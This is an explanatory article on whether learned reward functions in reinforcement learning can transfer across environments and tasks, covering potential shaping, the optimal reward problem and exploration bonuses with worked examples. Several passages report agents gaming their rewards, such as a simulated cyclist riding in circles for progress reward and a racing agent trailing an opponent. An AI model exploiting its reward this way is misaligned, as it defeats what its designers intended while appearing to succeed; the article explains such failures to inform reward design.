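# Can a Learned Reward Function Be Universal? Transfer of Rewards across Environments and Tasks

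## What is a learned reward function, and what would make one universal?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a running total of scores. The reward function is the rule that assigns a score to what has just happened. For most of the field's history, people wrote a new reward function by hand for each problem. A learned reward function instead comes from data or an automated search. It may be a neural network trained on people's judgements, a set of weights inferred from an expert's behaviour, or the best of many candidate rules. Whether one such function can serve every environment or every task, or whether each domain needs its own, depends on what "universal" is taken to mean.

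### States, actions and returns

At each step, the agent is in a state, which describes its situation, and picks an action. The environment, which is the world the agent acts in, then moves to a next state. The environment's dynamics are the rule that gives the next state, or the probability of each possible next state, for each state and action. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions.

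What the agent tries to make large is the return, the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, keeps the total reward finite when the interaction never ends and favours reaching a goal sooner (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

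Murphy's example is a column of five cells. The agent can move up or down, the episode ends when it enters the top or bottom cell, and the only reward is 1 for entering the bottom one. Suppose the agent starts in the middle and γ is 0.9. Going straight down takes two steps and returns 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Going up once and then down takes four steps and returns 0.9³ = 0.729, so down is the better first move. If γ were 0, only the next reward would count, and both first moves would return 0. If γ were 1, both routes would return 1, so the return would not favor the shorter one.

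### The task's reward and the agent's reward

An agent can train on a different reward from the one that defines success. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard terms for these two rewards. Extrinsic reward, or task reward, defines the task and expresses what the designer wants. Intrinsic reward is meant to help the agent learn, and is judged by how much extrinsic reward the agent earns as a result. The measure is often lifetime return, which is all the extrinsic reward the agent collects throughout its learning, including during its clumsy early attempts.

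OpenAI's system for the team video game Dota 2 shows why designers might use one reward to define the goal and another for training. The goal was to win, but the designers trained the system on a weighted sum of many signals from the game. When they rewarded only wins and penalised only losses, training was an order of magnitude slower, according to *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024). A more generic training aid is the exploration bonus, an extra reward for visiting states or trying actions that the agent knows little about.

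Barto, Singh and Lewis argue in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that extrinsic and intrinsic reward can't be distinguished by whether they come from outside or inside the agent, because every reward signal arises inside it. How rewarding food is, for example, depends on the animal's hunger as well as on the food. They find no sharp boundary between the two kinds of reward, only a continuum that depends on how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to evolutionary success. For engineering purposes, it is enough to distinguish them by role. Extrinsic reward specifies what someone has decided counts as success, and intrinsic reward is anything else in the training signal, which is there to help the agent succeed.

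### Where learned rewards come from

One way to learn a reward function is by search. Barto and colleagues fix a learning agent, a collection of environments and a measure of success. They then let the agent learn under each candidate reward function and keep the one that leads to the most success on average. Finding this function is called the optimal reward problem, and the solution can differ from the task's own reward. Zheng and colleagues pursue the same aim without trying candidates one by one. Their reward function is a neural network, and they adjust its weights by following the gradient of lifetime return.

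*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, treats inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. This is useful because recordings of skilled behaviour are often easier to get than a formula for it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a well-known application in which researchers recorded an expert helicopter operator, inferred the operator's preferences over 24 features of flight, and used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres. But the inference is ambiguous because many reward functions fit the same recordings, including one that is zero everywhere.

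People can also judge behaviour instead of demonstrating it. They compare two attempts, give a rating, or click when something goes well, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict their judgements. It can then score far more behaviour than people could. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that an exploration bonus is added to a task reward, whereas a reward model usually replaces the task reward, leaving no independent statement of the goal in the training signal.

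### Potential shaping

Rewards added to help an agent learn can teach it the wrong behavior. Bahrpeyma recounts the standard example, from 1998, of an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The designers added a reward for making progress, and the agent learned to ride in circles to collect it repeatedly. In Murphy's football example, a player who gets a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it, step away and touch it again instead of playing the match.

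Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential function Φ to a topography laid over the states. An agent earns a bonus for moving uphill and loses it when it moves back down, so going in circles earns no net bonus.

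The proof is a telescoping sum. Over a path s₀, s₁, …, s_T the added rewards, each with its discount, come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γ^T Φ(s_T) − γ^(T−1) Φ(s_(T−1))].

Every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum reduces to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). In tasks that never end, the first term tends to zero if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. In tasks that end, it is zero if Φ is set to zero in the final states. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on the starting state, so it shifts every policy's return from that state by the same amount and the best policy remains the best.

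In the column of cells, for example, the three inner cells could have potentials of 1, 2 and 3 from top to bottom, and the two end cells zero. From the middle, a first step down then earns an immediate reward of 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 and a first step up earns −1.1, so the agent gets guidance before it reaches the goal. The full returns are −1.1 for the direct route and −1.271 for the detour. Both are lower than before by exactly 2, the potential of the starting cell, so the difference between them is unchanged.

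That derivation does not use the dynamics. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) states formally that the original and shaped rewards have the same optimal policies under any dynamics. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that when the dynamics are unknown, potential shaping is the only kind of added reward guaranteed to leave the optimal policies unchanged. A universal reward function would therefore be a family of reward functions, since adding potential shaping or multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant does not change which behaviour is best.

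The guarantee covers the best policy but not how fast an agent finds it. Wiewiora proved that, for an agent that keeps its estimates in a table, potential shaping is equivalent to adding Φ to the initial estimates. The potential therefore acts as a first guess, and a poor one can slow learning. The shaping term also has to use the state that actually comes next. An inferred reward may instead have the old environment's next states built into it, and *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) warns that such a reward may no longer lead to optimal behaviour once the dynamics change.

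### Three meanings of "universal"

A reward transfers across dynamics if it still leads to the right behaviour when the environment works differently but the goal stays the same. Suppose the controls in the column of cells change so that "up" moves the agent down. An agent retrained on the old reward, 1 for entering the bottom cell, will learn to press "up", which is now correct.

Transfer across tasks means that one reward function scores behavior correctly for many different goals, usually by taking a description of the goal as input. Researchers write such a function as R(s, a | g), where g is the goal. Murphy describes one example, MineCLIP, a reward model for the video game Minecraft trained on a large collection of videos paired with text. It takes the last few frames of play and a sentence such as "shear the sheep to obtain wool", and gives a high score when the two match. Transfer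 is hardest when the sentence or scene is unlike any in the training data.

An intrinsic reward is general-purpose if it helps agents learn in environments unlike those in which researchers found it. It doesn't have to identify a goal. A bonus for rarely tried actions might qualify, because an agent can count how often it has tried each action as easily in a maze as in a card game.

A reward function can easily have one of these properties without the others. The reward for entering the bottom cell still works after the rewiring, but it is useless to someone who wants the agent to reach the top. The bonus for rarely tried actions applies almost anywhere, but an agent trained on this bonus alone would never settle at the goal. A model like MineCLIP could score a thousand Minecraft tasks correctly and fail on video of a real farm. All three properties differ from the "reward is enough" thesis,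 which holds roughly that maximising reward could be sufficient for intelligence and leaves open whether different environments could share a reward.

A claim that a reward function is universal needs a test on environments or goals that played no part in building it. Without that test, a lookup table could qualify. Someone could write a reward for every environment studied so far and combine them in a program that checks which environment it is in. Mathematically, that program is a single function, but it has no reward for a new environment until somebody writes one.

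The other is a function that passes on whatever task reward somebody else supplies. It is right everywhere only because the supplied reward is. Reading the task reward does not by itself disqualify a function. The network of Zheng and colleagues, for example, takes the agent's whole history as input, including past extrinsic rewards, and uses it to steer exploration. The fair measure for such a function is how much more lifetime return the agent collects with it than with the task reward alone.

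### Why it matters whether rewards carry over

A pass-through function hides the work of defining rewards, which is the main practical problem. Mathewson argues that reinforcement learning will not work in the real world if a person must first define the reward for each new environment. In the racing game Gran Turismo, for example, Sony's researchers rewarded their agent for progress around the track, but behind a fast opponent it would simply follow and collect the reward. They had to add a separate reward for overtaking, and the agent also had to respect racing's loosely specified rules of sportsmanship.

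Learning a new reward for each domain takes labour and also creates risks for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. A learned reward can fit all its training data yet miss the person's intent and respond unpredictably to unfamiliar objects, a failure that *GIFT* (2026) describes in robots. If rewards are domain-specific, a general agent needs new supervision in every domain it enters, and people must check that supervision each time, even for tasks they could not do themselves. A reward that transferred across domains would let people reuse one careful check, but any mistake they missed would transfer too.

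### "What" against "how"

The classic reason to hope that a learned reward will transfer is that a reward captures what to achieve, while a policy captures how to achieve it. In 2000, Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the argument that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the effects of actions, can make a learned policy unusable, with no straightforward way to repair it. The same change doesn't alter the goal, and if the environment gains new states, the reward probably only needs to be extended to cover them.

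Zheng and colleagues tested this directly in a small grid world containing three objects. The objects' values varied from one agent's lifetime to the next, so each new agent had to find out which was worth collecting. The researchers trained an intrinsic reward network across many such lifetimes, then used it to train new agents with different controls. Some had left swapped with right and up with down, while others had four extra diagonal moves. The reward helped both groups, and it also helped agents that used a different learning algorithm from the one used during its training. Two methods that transfer a trained policy instead, MAML and RL², did poorly with the swapped controls and could not be applied to the extra moves or the new algorithm. The learned reward transferred because the network scored changes of state and ignored the actions that produced them.

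A reward affects behaviour only through learning, so each new agent started from random actions, and RL² did better where nothing had changed. The experiment is good evidence that a reward can transfer across a change of controls, which is a modest kind of transfer across dynamics, but it used a toy world where the goal stayed the same. It did not include unrelated tasks or unfamiliar environments.

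The argument also has a gap that no experiment with a single reward can close. The true goal stays the same when the environment changes, but a learned reward is only an estimate of that goal. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) includes a proof that even unlimited feedback in one environment can fail to determine the reward an agent will need in another.

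## Why would the best reward for an agent differ from the task's own reward?

Even when a designer knows exactly what an agent should achieve, the agent may do better if it is trained on a different reward. The task reward can stay at zero for thousands of steps, and an agent with a short life, a poor memory or little foresight may never learn how to increase it. The best training reward therefore depends on the agent as well as the goal, which is a problem for anyone hoping for a general-purpose intrinsic reward.

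### The optimal reward problem

Animals find exploring rewarding as well as eating, although natural selection counts only reproductive success. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which built-in reward would bring a learning agent the most success over a range of environments. Written as a formula, as Singh, Lewis and colleagues did in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* a year later, the optimal reward is

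r* = arg max_(r ∈ R) E_(M ∼ P) E_(h ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩) [F(h)].

R is the set of candidate rewards, which must include the task reward. A is the learning agent, and A(r) is that agent equipped with reward r. M is an environment drawn from the distribution P. The history h records everything the agent observes and does in M over its lifetime, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. Fitness corresponds to lifetime return, and in these experiments it is the amount the agent eats. Each E is an average, the first over environments and the second over possible histories in an environment. The arg max picks the candidate reward with the highest average fitness.

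Since the task reward is among the candidates, r* can't do worse than the task reward on average across the environments in P, though it might in other environments.

### Thirst and boxes

The first experiment used a 6 × 6 grid with internal walls. Food was in one corner and water in another, and their locations changed between lives but not within a life. Each meal added 1 to the agent's fitness, and drinking added nothing. But a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink it became thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent learned by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of the estimated return from each action in each state. Each life lasted 75,000 steps. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning one number to each combination of hunger and thirst.

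The best reward function assigned −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry only, 1.0 for being thirsty only and 0.5 for being neither. A hungry agent therefore received 0.04 less reward per step when it was also thirsty, even though the fitness measure doesn't include thirst. Performance was highest at that penalty. With some other reward functions, agents spent far less time thirsty but didn't eat often enough.

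Part of the advantage over the plain task reward seems to come from encouraging exploration. A positive reward for eating and zero for everything else did very badly, presumably because it never goes negative. A small negative reward makes every action the agent has tried look worse than those it hasn't, so the agent explores. The researchers therefore also searched for the best pair of values, one for having eaten and one for all other states. The rewards that beat that pair all penalised thirst.

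In the boxes experiment, the grid held two boxes in two of its four corners, which makes six possible environments. A closed box contained food, but the agent had to eat on the step after opening it, before the food escaped. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 per step. The researchers tried 54,000 rewards under two conditions. In the constant condition, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the step condition, a life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half, so nothing the agent did could raise its fitness until then. These were the winning rewards:

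| State | Constant condition | Step condition |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

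Both winning rewards value a half-open box above every other hungry state, so the agent opens boxes even when they are empty. In the step condition, it spent the foodless half of its life learning the way to the boxes and was ready when food appeared. An agent using the best version of the task reward still had to learn that opening boxes leads to food. It then mostly stayed near one box, waiting for it to close, while the agent using the winning reward ran between the two boxes and ate from both. Singh and colleagues chose the closing probability to make running between the boxes worthwhile. Their result shows that a reward for play can beat the task reward, but not how often it would do so in environments that weren't designed to favor it.

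*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) simulates the evolution of reward functions without a designer's search. Agents inherit a mutated copy of their parent's reward function, and those that keep up their energy live longer and have more children. Positive rewards for food evolved in this simulation too.

### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

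In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that a good intrinsic reward compensates for the agent's limits. A short proof shows that an agent without limits would not need one.

Let J(π) be the expected fitness of a policy π over the distribution of environments, where π may depend on the whole history so far, and let J* be the highest value that any policy reaches. Suppose an agent reaches J* when given the task reward. With any other reward r, it follows some policy π_r, and J(π_r) ≤ J* by definition. So no other reward can beat the task reward for this agent.

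Few agents meet that condition, which requires an agent to do as well as possible over its whole life, including the time it spends finding out which environment it is in. Q-learning falls short even where it would eventually find the optimal policy, because its early mistakes also lower its fitness.

An agent with a short planning horizon can miss the goal even if it knows the dynamics. In the earlier column of five cells, the agent starts in the middle and earns a reward of 1 at the bottom. If it looks only one step ahead, both moves from the middle earn 0, so it chooses between them at random. If it goes down, it is next to the goal and enters it on the next move. If it goes up, it chooses at random again and either leaves by the top or returns to the middle. Its chance p of reaching the goal therefore satisfies p = ½ + ½ × ½ × p, which gives p = 2/3. An agent that looks two steps ahead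 can see the goal from the middle and always reaches it.

Adding a bonus of 0.3 for every step down, including the last, makes the one-step agent walk straight to the goal. But with the same bonus, an agent that plans without limit and discounts by γ = 0.9 never finishes, because going straight down returns 0.3 + 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.47, while stepping down and up forever returns 0.3 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 1.58.

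Potential shaping protects the unlimited agent but can fail the short-sighted one. With the potentials of 1, 2 and 3 used earlier for the inner cells, the one-step agent correctly moves down from the middle. In the next cell, entering the goal earns 1 + 0 − 3 = −2 and going back up earns 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2. So it goes back up, and then down, and so on forever. The chances of reaching the goal are:

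| Training reward | Agent that looks one step ahead | Agent that plans without limit |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 2/3 | 1 |
| Task reward plus 0.3 per step down | 1 | 0 |
| Task reward plus shaping with potentials 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 |

Potentials of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 would have worked for both agents. But these are the optimal returns from the three inner cells, so a designer would have to solve the task to calculate them.

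The 0.3 bonus is an easy mistake to make because each step down is better than a step up. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) observed experts designing rewards and found that they typically judge actions one at a time like this, although the agent maximises total reward. It also found evidence that experts overfit their rewards. The hungry–thirsty world is still hard enough to test practitioners, and *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) used it in an 11-person study. Participants were given a score for how well a candidate reward agreed with human preferences between courses of behaviour. The score raised their success rate at picking rewards that produced good policies by 41%.

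Sorg and colleagues varied planning depth in a maze with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and whenever the agent ate it, another appeared at the end of a different one. The candidate rewards had the form

r(s, a) = β₁ × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took action a in state s. The second term is a bonus for doing something it hasn't done there lately. An agent with a planning depth of zero acted at random whatever its reward. At a depth of eight or more, it could foresee a meal from anywhere in the maze, and the task reward was already optimal. In between, the bonus helped, in some cases by as much as planning two steps further ahead.

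The bonus mattered far more when the agent could plan without limit but could see the worm only when standing on it. Singh and colleagues found that over 10,000 steps, an agent given the task reward ate 1.086 worms on average, while an agent moving at random ate 60.51. With the best reward, which put weights of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on the bonus, the agent ate 408.70. The agent modeled the maze as if its current observation were all it needed, so it kept predicting food where it had already eaten. With the task reward it got stuck there, whereas the bonus kept it moving through the corridors. In longer runs by Sorg and colleagues, an agent that also remembered where it had already looked ate 0.1153 worms per step, against 0.0745 for the one with the bonus.

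Potential shaping could not have produced this gain, because it doesn't change which plan is best under the agent's faulty model. A bonus that faded over time would have helped only for a while, because the agent has to search for every new worm.

### How the length of a life changes the best reward

If the best reward makes up for an agent's limits, it should change when those limits do. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, tested this in a grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. A worm was worth 0.04 and a fish 1, but to catch a fish the agent had to carry a worm across the grid without eating it. The agent needed about 12,000 steps to learn to do that.

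Sorg searched for the best reward for agents with lifetimes of 1,000 to 50,000 steps, in increments of 1,000. Agents given the best reward ate almost nothing but worms when their lifetimes were 25,000 steps or shorter, and fished when they were longer. For lifetimes of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the best reward strongly favoured worms and penalised fish, the opposite of the task reward, because the agent had time to learn to fish but not enough time left to benefit. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward penalised worms, which stopped the agent from eating its bait.

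Sorg compared the best reward with the task reward plus the best constant found. With the task reward plus that constant, agents switched to fishing only when a life lasted 40,000 steps. The best reward had only a slight advantage for lives of up to 25,000 steps, so reversing the task's preferences gained little there. For lives longer than 40,000 steps, its advantage was about 450 units of return. The switching point also depended on how often the agent acted at random. Agents that did so more often ate more bait by accident, so fishing was worthwhile only in longer lives.

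The best reward can even change as an agent learns. In a proof in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), the designer first penalises one highly suboptimal action, then adds a penalty for the next once the learner has stopped taking the first.

This favours domain-specific rewards. If adding 1,000 steps to an agent's life can reverse the best reward values for worms and fish, no fixed set of values will suit every agent, even in one small grid.

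### What a reward keeps when environments vary

When the search covers many environments at once, however, a single reward that does well in all of them can capture only what they share, and the agent has to learn the rest during its life. In the boxes experiment, the reward favoured opening boxes and the agent learned where they were. This division was partly due to the researchers, who had excluded the agent's location from the candidate rewards in both the boxes and the hungry–thirsty experiments, so a reward tied to one layout could not have been selected.

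Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, removed that restriction in the hungry–thirsty world. Niekum evolved reward functions using genetic programming, which breeds small programs by keeping and varying the more successful ones. When the programs took only hunger and thirst as inputs, the evolved reward beat the best of the original 3,240, since evolution was not confined to a coarse list of values. Adding the agent's coordinates produced a slightly better reward. Adding two or four irrelevant variables with random values slowed the search relatively little. Evolution can apparently find which variables matter across environments without a person choosing the inputs, at least in a world this small.

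In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) name three kinds of problem where searching for a reward might be particularly useful: distributions of environments, environments that change over time, and short agent lifetimes. W. Langdon's bibliography entry for the paper describes the improvement as slight in static environments and larger when the environment changes or the agent's life is short. That fits Sorg's account, because an agent with plenty of time in an unchanging environment has fewer limitations for the reward to offset.

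A reward can also depend on the agent's own learning instead of on things like worms and thirst. Sorg and colleagues built two worlds that each broke an assumption in the agent's model. One had a dark room where the agent couldn't tell two locations apart, and the other had a fan that blew it away from the food. Each candidate reward combined the task reward, a penalty for places where the agent's model made large errors, and a bonus for rarely tried actions. They found the best weights for each world and then swapped them.

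| Training reward | Worms per step, dark room | Worms per step, windy world |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best for the dark room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best for the windy world | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Optimal behaviour | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

Each reward worked almost as well in the other world as in its own. This is a small but real case of a general-purpose intrinsic reward, and it worked because the same agent had a similar weakness in both worlds. The test was easy, since the best route in each world was the long way around the trouble spot, and Sorg and colleagues call it preliminary. It does not show that the reward would help an agent with a different weakness.

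### Learning a rule that produces rewards

A fixed intrinsic reward transfers less well to a new task than to a new layout. Guo, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Mapping for Transfer in Long-Lived Agents* (2013), studied an agent that faced 200 tasks in a row in a three-corridor maze. It could eat food or repair a shelter that broke with probability 0.1 per step, and each task set its own bonus for eating and penalty for a broken shelter. The agent planned by simulating possible futures only two steps ahead. Its intrinsic reward was the task reward plus a term, with an adjustable weight, for visiting places it had not been to recently. No single weight suited every task. The best weight was positive when food mattered most, but negative when the shelter did, because the agent then needed to stay nearby to repair it.

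Guo and colleagues therefore had the agent learn a mapping from task rewards to intrinsic rewards. During each task, the agent adjusted the weight by following the gradient of the task's return. It then stored the task's reward with the final weight, and used regression on all the stored pairs to choose a starting weight for the next task. This agent did best whether tasks lasted 50, 200 or 500 steps on average, and using the same computing time for more planning did not work as well. A simpler agent started each task with the last weight from the previous one. It did better than an agent that started afresh each time when tasks lasted 50 steps, but worse when they lasted 500, because a weight well adapted to one task could be badly wrong for the next.

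The researchers also tested the mapping on routing packets through a network. Tasks differed in the weight given to delay, lost packets and power use, in where packets were headed, or in both. The mapping did best in all three cases, ahead of a method that reused whole policies from earlier tasks.

Guo and colleagues give the familiar reason for expecting rewards to transfer, that they specify what to do but not how. Their routing experiment illustrates this poorly, because its intrinsic reward had a separate number for each combination of packet destination and action. That was enough to encode any policy, so the reward could carry much of the "how". When the traffic changed, the mapping from tasks to rewards also received the new traffic pattern as an input. The agent had learned a rule for fitting a reward to a task and its dynamics, and it could apply that rule only when someone described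 both in terms the rule already used.

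## When is the task reward plus a shrinking exploration bonus enough?

Guo and colleagues' agent added a term for visiting unfamiliar places to each task's own reward, and it needed a new weight for that term whenever the task changed. A simpler design would keep one formula for every task and let the extra term fade by itself:

training reward = r_ext(s, a) + β/√n(s, a).

Here r_ext is the task reward, n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and the constant β sets the size of the bonus. The bonus encourages the agent to try actions it has rarely taken in a given state. As n grows, the bonus shrinks towards zero, leaving only the task reward. If this worked in every environment, the bonus would be a general-purpose intrinsic reward, which is what "universal" means here.

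Many methods add an exploration bonus to another reward. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) defines the agent's total reward as the task reward plus a weighted intrinsic reward. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets the designer shrink this weight over time, and *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* adds a bonus of λ/√N(s) to a second, learned term. All three present the sum as a way to improve learning, not as the form that every intrinsic reward must take. The stronger idea, that intrinsic reward is just the task reward plus a vanishing bonus, is a natural reading of some theorems about small environments. An automated search over programs later found a related formula whose weights change over time.

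### Two arms and a bonus

The simplest case is a slot machine with several arms, where there is only one state and the agent has to find the arm that pays best. Let β be 1. The first arm has paid 0.5 on average over 100 pulls, so its score is 0.5 + 1/√100 = 0.6. The second has paid 0.4 on average over 4 pulls, so its score is 0.4 + 1/√4 = 0.9. The agent therefore pulls the second arm, even though its average is lower so far.

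If the second arm keeps giving a reward of 0.4, its score is 0.73 after 9 pulls and 0.65 after 16, and it ties with the first arm at 0.6 after 25. From then on the agent mostly pulls the first arm. The first arm's bonus is also shrinking, so the agent sometimes returns to the second, but never after the second arm's hundredth pull, when it scores 0.5 and the first arm still scores slightly more. In general, an arm that is worse by Δ gets at most about (β/Δ)² pulls. Here that is 100 pulls, each earning 0.1 less than the first arm would, which is a small loss over a long life.

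If the second arm had been the better one but had given low rewards by chance in its first 4 pulls, those extra pulls would probably have revealed this. An agent without the bonus would have kept pulling the first arm and missed the better one.

### What the guarantees cover

The same principle, optimism about the unknown, extends to environments with many states. The agent estimates the dynamics and rewards from its experience, then plans as if the bonus were real:

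Q(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + β/√n(s, a) + γ Σ_(s′) T̂(s′ | s, a) max_(a′) Q(s′, a′).

Q(s, a) is the estimated return from taking action a in state s, r̂ is the average reward so far, and T̂ is the observed frequency of each next state. Because the bonus is part of the planning equation, the agent will travel to reach something unfamiliar. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 two moves away adds 0.81 to the value of the route to it.

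Strehl and Littman proved a guarantee for this kind of bonus in their work on Model-Based Interval Estimation. According to Rao and Whiteson, an agent using such methods acts near-optimally, with high probability, on all but a polynomial number of steps. "Polynomial" means that this number grows no faster than some fixed power of quantities such as the number of states and the accuracy demanded.

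The proof uses the fact that, if β is large enough, the agent's estimates are almost certainly too high. If the estimated value of its plan is still close to the true value, the plan is near-optimal. Otherwise, the plan must lead through states and actions that the agent has rarely tried. Trying them raises their counts, so this can happen only a limited number of times.

The guarantee depends on substantial assumptions. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) notes that Strehl and Littman considered discrete state spaces. The agent must also recognise its current state, which Sorg and colleagues' agent could not do in the worm maze, and the environment's rules must stay the same. The guarantee compares the agent with the best behaviour from its current state, so an early irreversible mistake does not count against the agent.

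β also has to be large enough. By Hoeffding's inequality, if payouts lie between 0 and 1, the chance that an arm's true mean is more than β/√n above its average so far is at most e^(−2β²), which is 13.5% when β = 1. To bring the total chance of an error down to 1% when each of 10,000 state–action pairs is checked once, β must be about 2.6. If γ is 0.99 and rewards reach 1, returns can reach 100, and the same argument gives a β of about 260. So even in theory, β has to be fitted to the size of the environment, how far ahead the agent looks and the range of its rewards. Rao and Whiteson remark that Model-Based Interval Estimation requires careful parameter tuning in practice.

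### The Bayesian bonus

Kolter and Ng's *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* uses a different target, the performance of an ideal Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a probability for each way the environment might work, and updates it with experience. The ideal one accounts for what it will learn later when it plans, and explores only as far as it expects the knowledge to increase its reward. Computing that plan is intractable in all but very restricted cases. Kolter and Ng's agent instead plans with its current average beliefs and adds a bonus of β/(1 + n) to the reward. They prove that with high probability it performs within a small margin ε of the ideal after a polynomial number of steps.

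Their bonus shrinks much faster. In the two-arm example, with β = 1 in both cases, the second arm's scores would be:

| Pulls of the second arm, average payout 0.4 | Score with bonus 1/√n | Score with bonus 1/(1 + n) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| First arm, for comparison (average 0.5, 100 pulls) | 0.60 | 0.51 |

With the faster bonus, the agent stops pulling the second arm after 9 pulls instead of 100. This loses much less reward if the arm is bad. But an arm that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise has about a 10% chance of giving three or fewer rewards in its first nine pulls. Its score would then be at most 0.43, and the agent would never pull the better arm again. The random error in an average shrinks like 1/√n, so a bonus that shrinks faster eventually becomes too small to compensate for it.

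Whether that counts as a failure depends on the standard. An ideal Bayesian agent also gives up on some options that would have been best, because checking them is likely to lose more reward than it gains. In a 2024 version of their work on shaping, Lidayan and colleagues point out that algorithms guaranteed to find the optimal policy "may well be over-exploring". How fast the bonus should shrink therefore depends on how much time the agent has. With the 1/√n bonus, an agent with 20 pulls left would use them all on the second arm if that arm kept giving a reward of 0.4.

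### Shaping over what the agent knows

Count bonuses are not potential shaping as Ng, Harada and Russell define it, because they depend on the agent's history and not just on the state. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) extends the theory to cover them. It pairs the physical state s with the whole history h of what the agent has seen, done and received. These pairs are the states of a larger environment, a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), in which learning is also a change of state.

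The value of such a pair, meaning the return that an ideal Bayesian agent would expect from it, splits into two parts:

V(s, h) = [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)] + V(s, h₀),

where h₀ is the history at the start, before the agent has learned anything. The bracket is the value of information: how much more the ideal agent could earn from s because of what it has learned. The last term is the value of opportunity, what s is worth on prior knowledge alone. Searching an empty section of a maze has positive information value because it narrows the remaining search. Standing near a known goal has opportunity value.

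Many common algorithms act as if their current beliefs were final, so they ignore the value of information. An exploration bonus adds back an approximation of that value. On this account, whether the bonus helps or misleads the agent depends on whether it tracks the value of what the agent would learn.

The correction may even need to discourage exploration. Lidayan and colleagues trained a system to discover learning strategies for a two-armed machine with 10 pulls, where one arm gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Early in training, its strategies explored too much, so an exploration bonus would have encouraged the wrong behavior. A shaping term that encouraged pulling the first arm to give a reward helped.

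To bound the harm, Lidayan and colleagues use the same difference formula as classic shaping, with a potential that can depend on the history:

F = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_(t−1)).

They prove that when a system searches for the best learning algorithm over a distribution of environments, additions of this form never change which algorithm is best, and that no other form guarantees this. In the two-arm experiment, the potential was the number of times the system had pulled whichever arm paid first. The system still reached the optimal strategy, and did so sooner. When the researchers gave the same number directly as a reward, the system settled on strategies that kept pulling that arm even when it was the 0.1 arm.

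The second result covers ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent learns a policy for a single environment. If φ never decreases during training and has an upper limit, then for any margin ε, after some point in training, the best policy under the shaped reward is within ε of the best under the task reward. This is because φ can increase by ε or more only finitely many times. After the last such increase, no policy can gain more than ε by raising φ.

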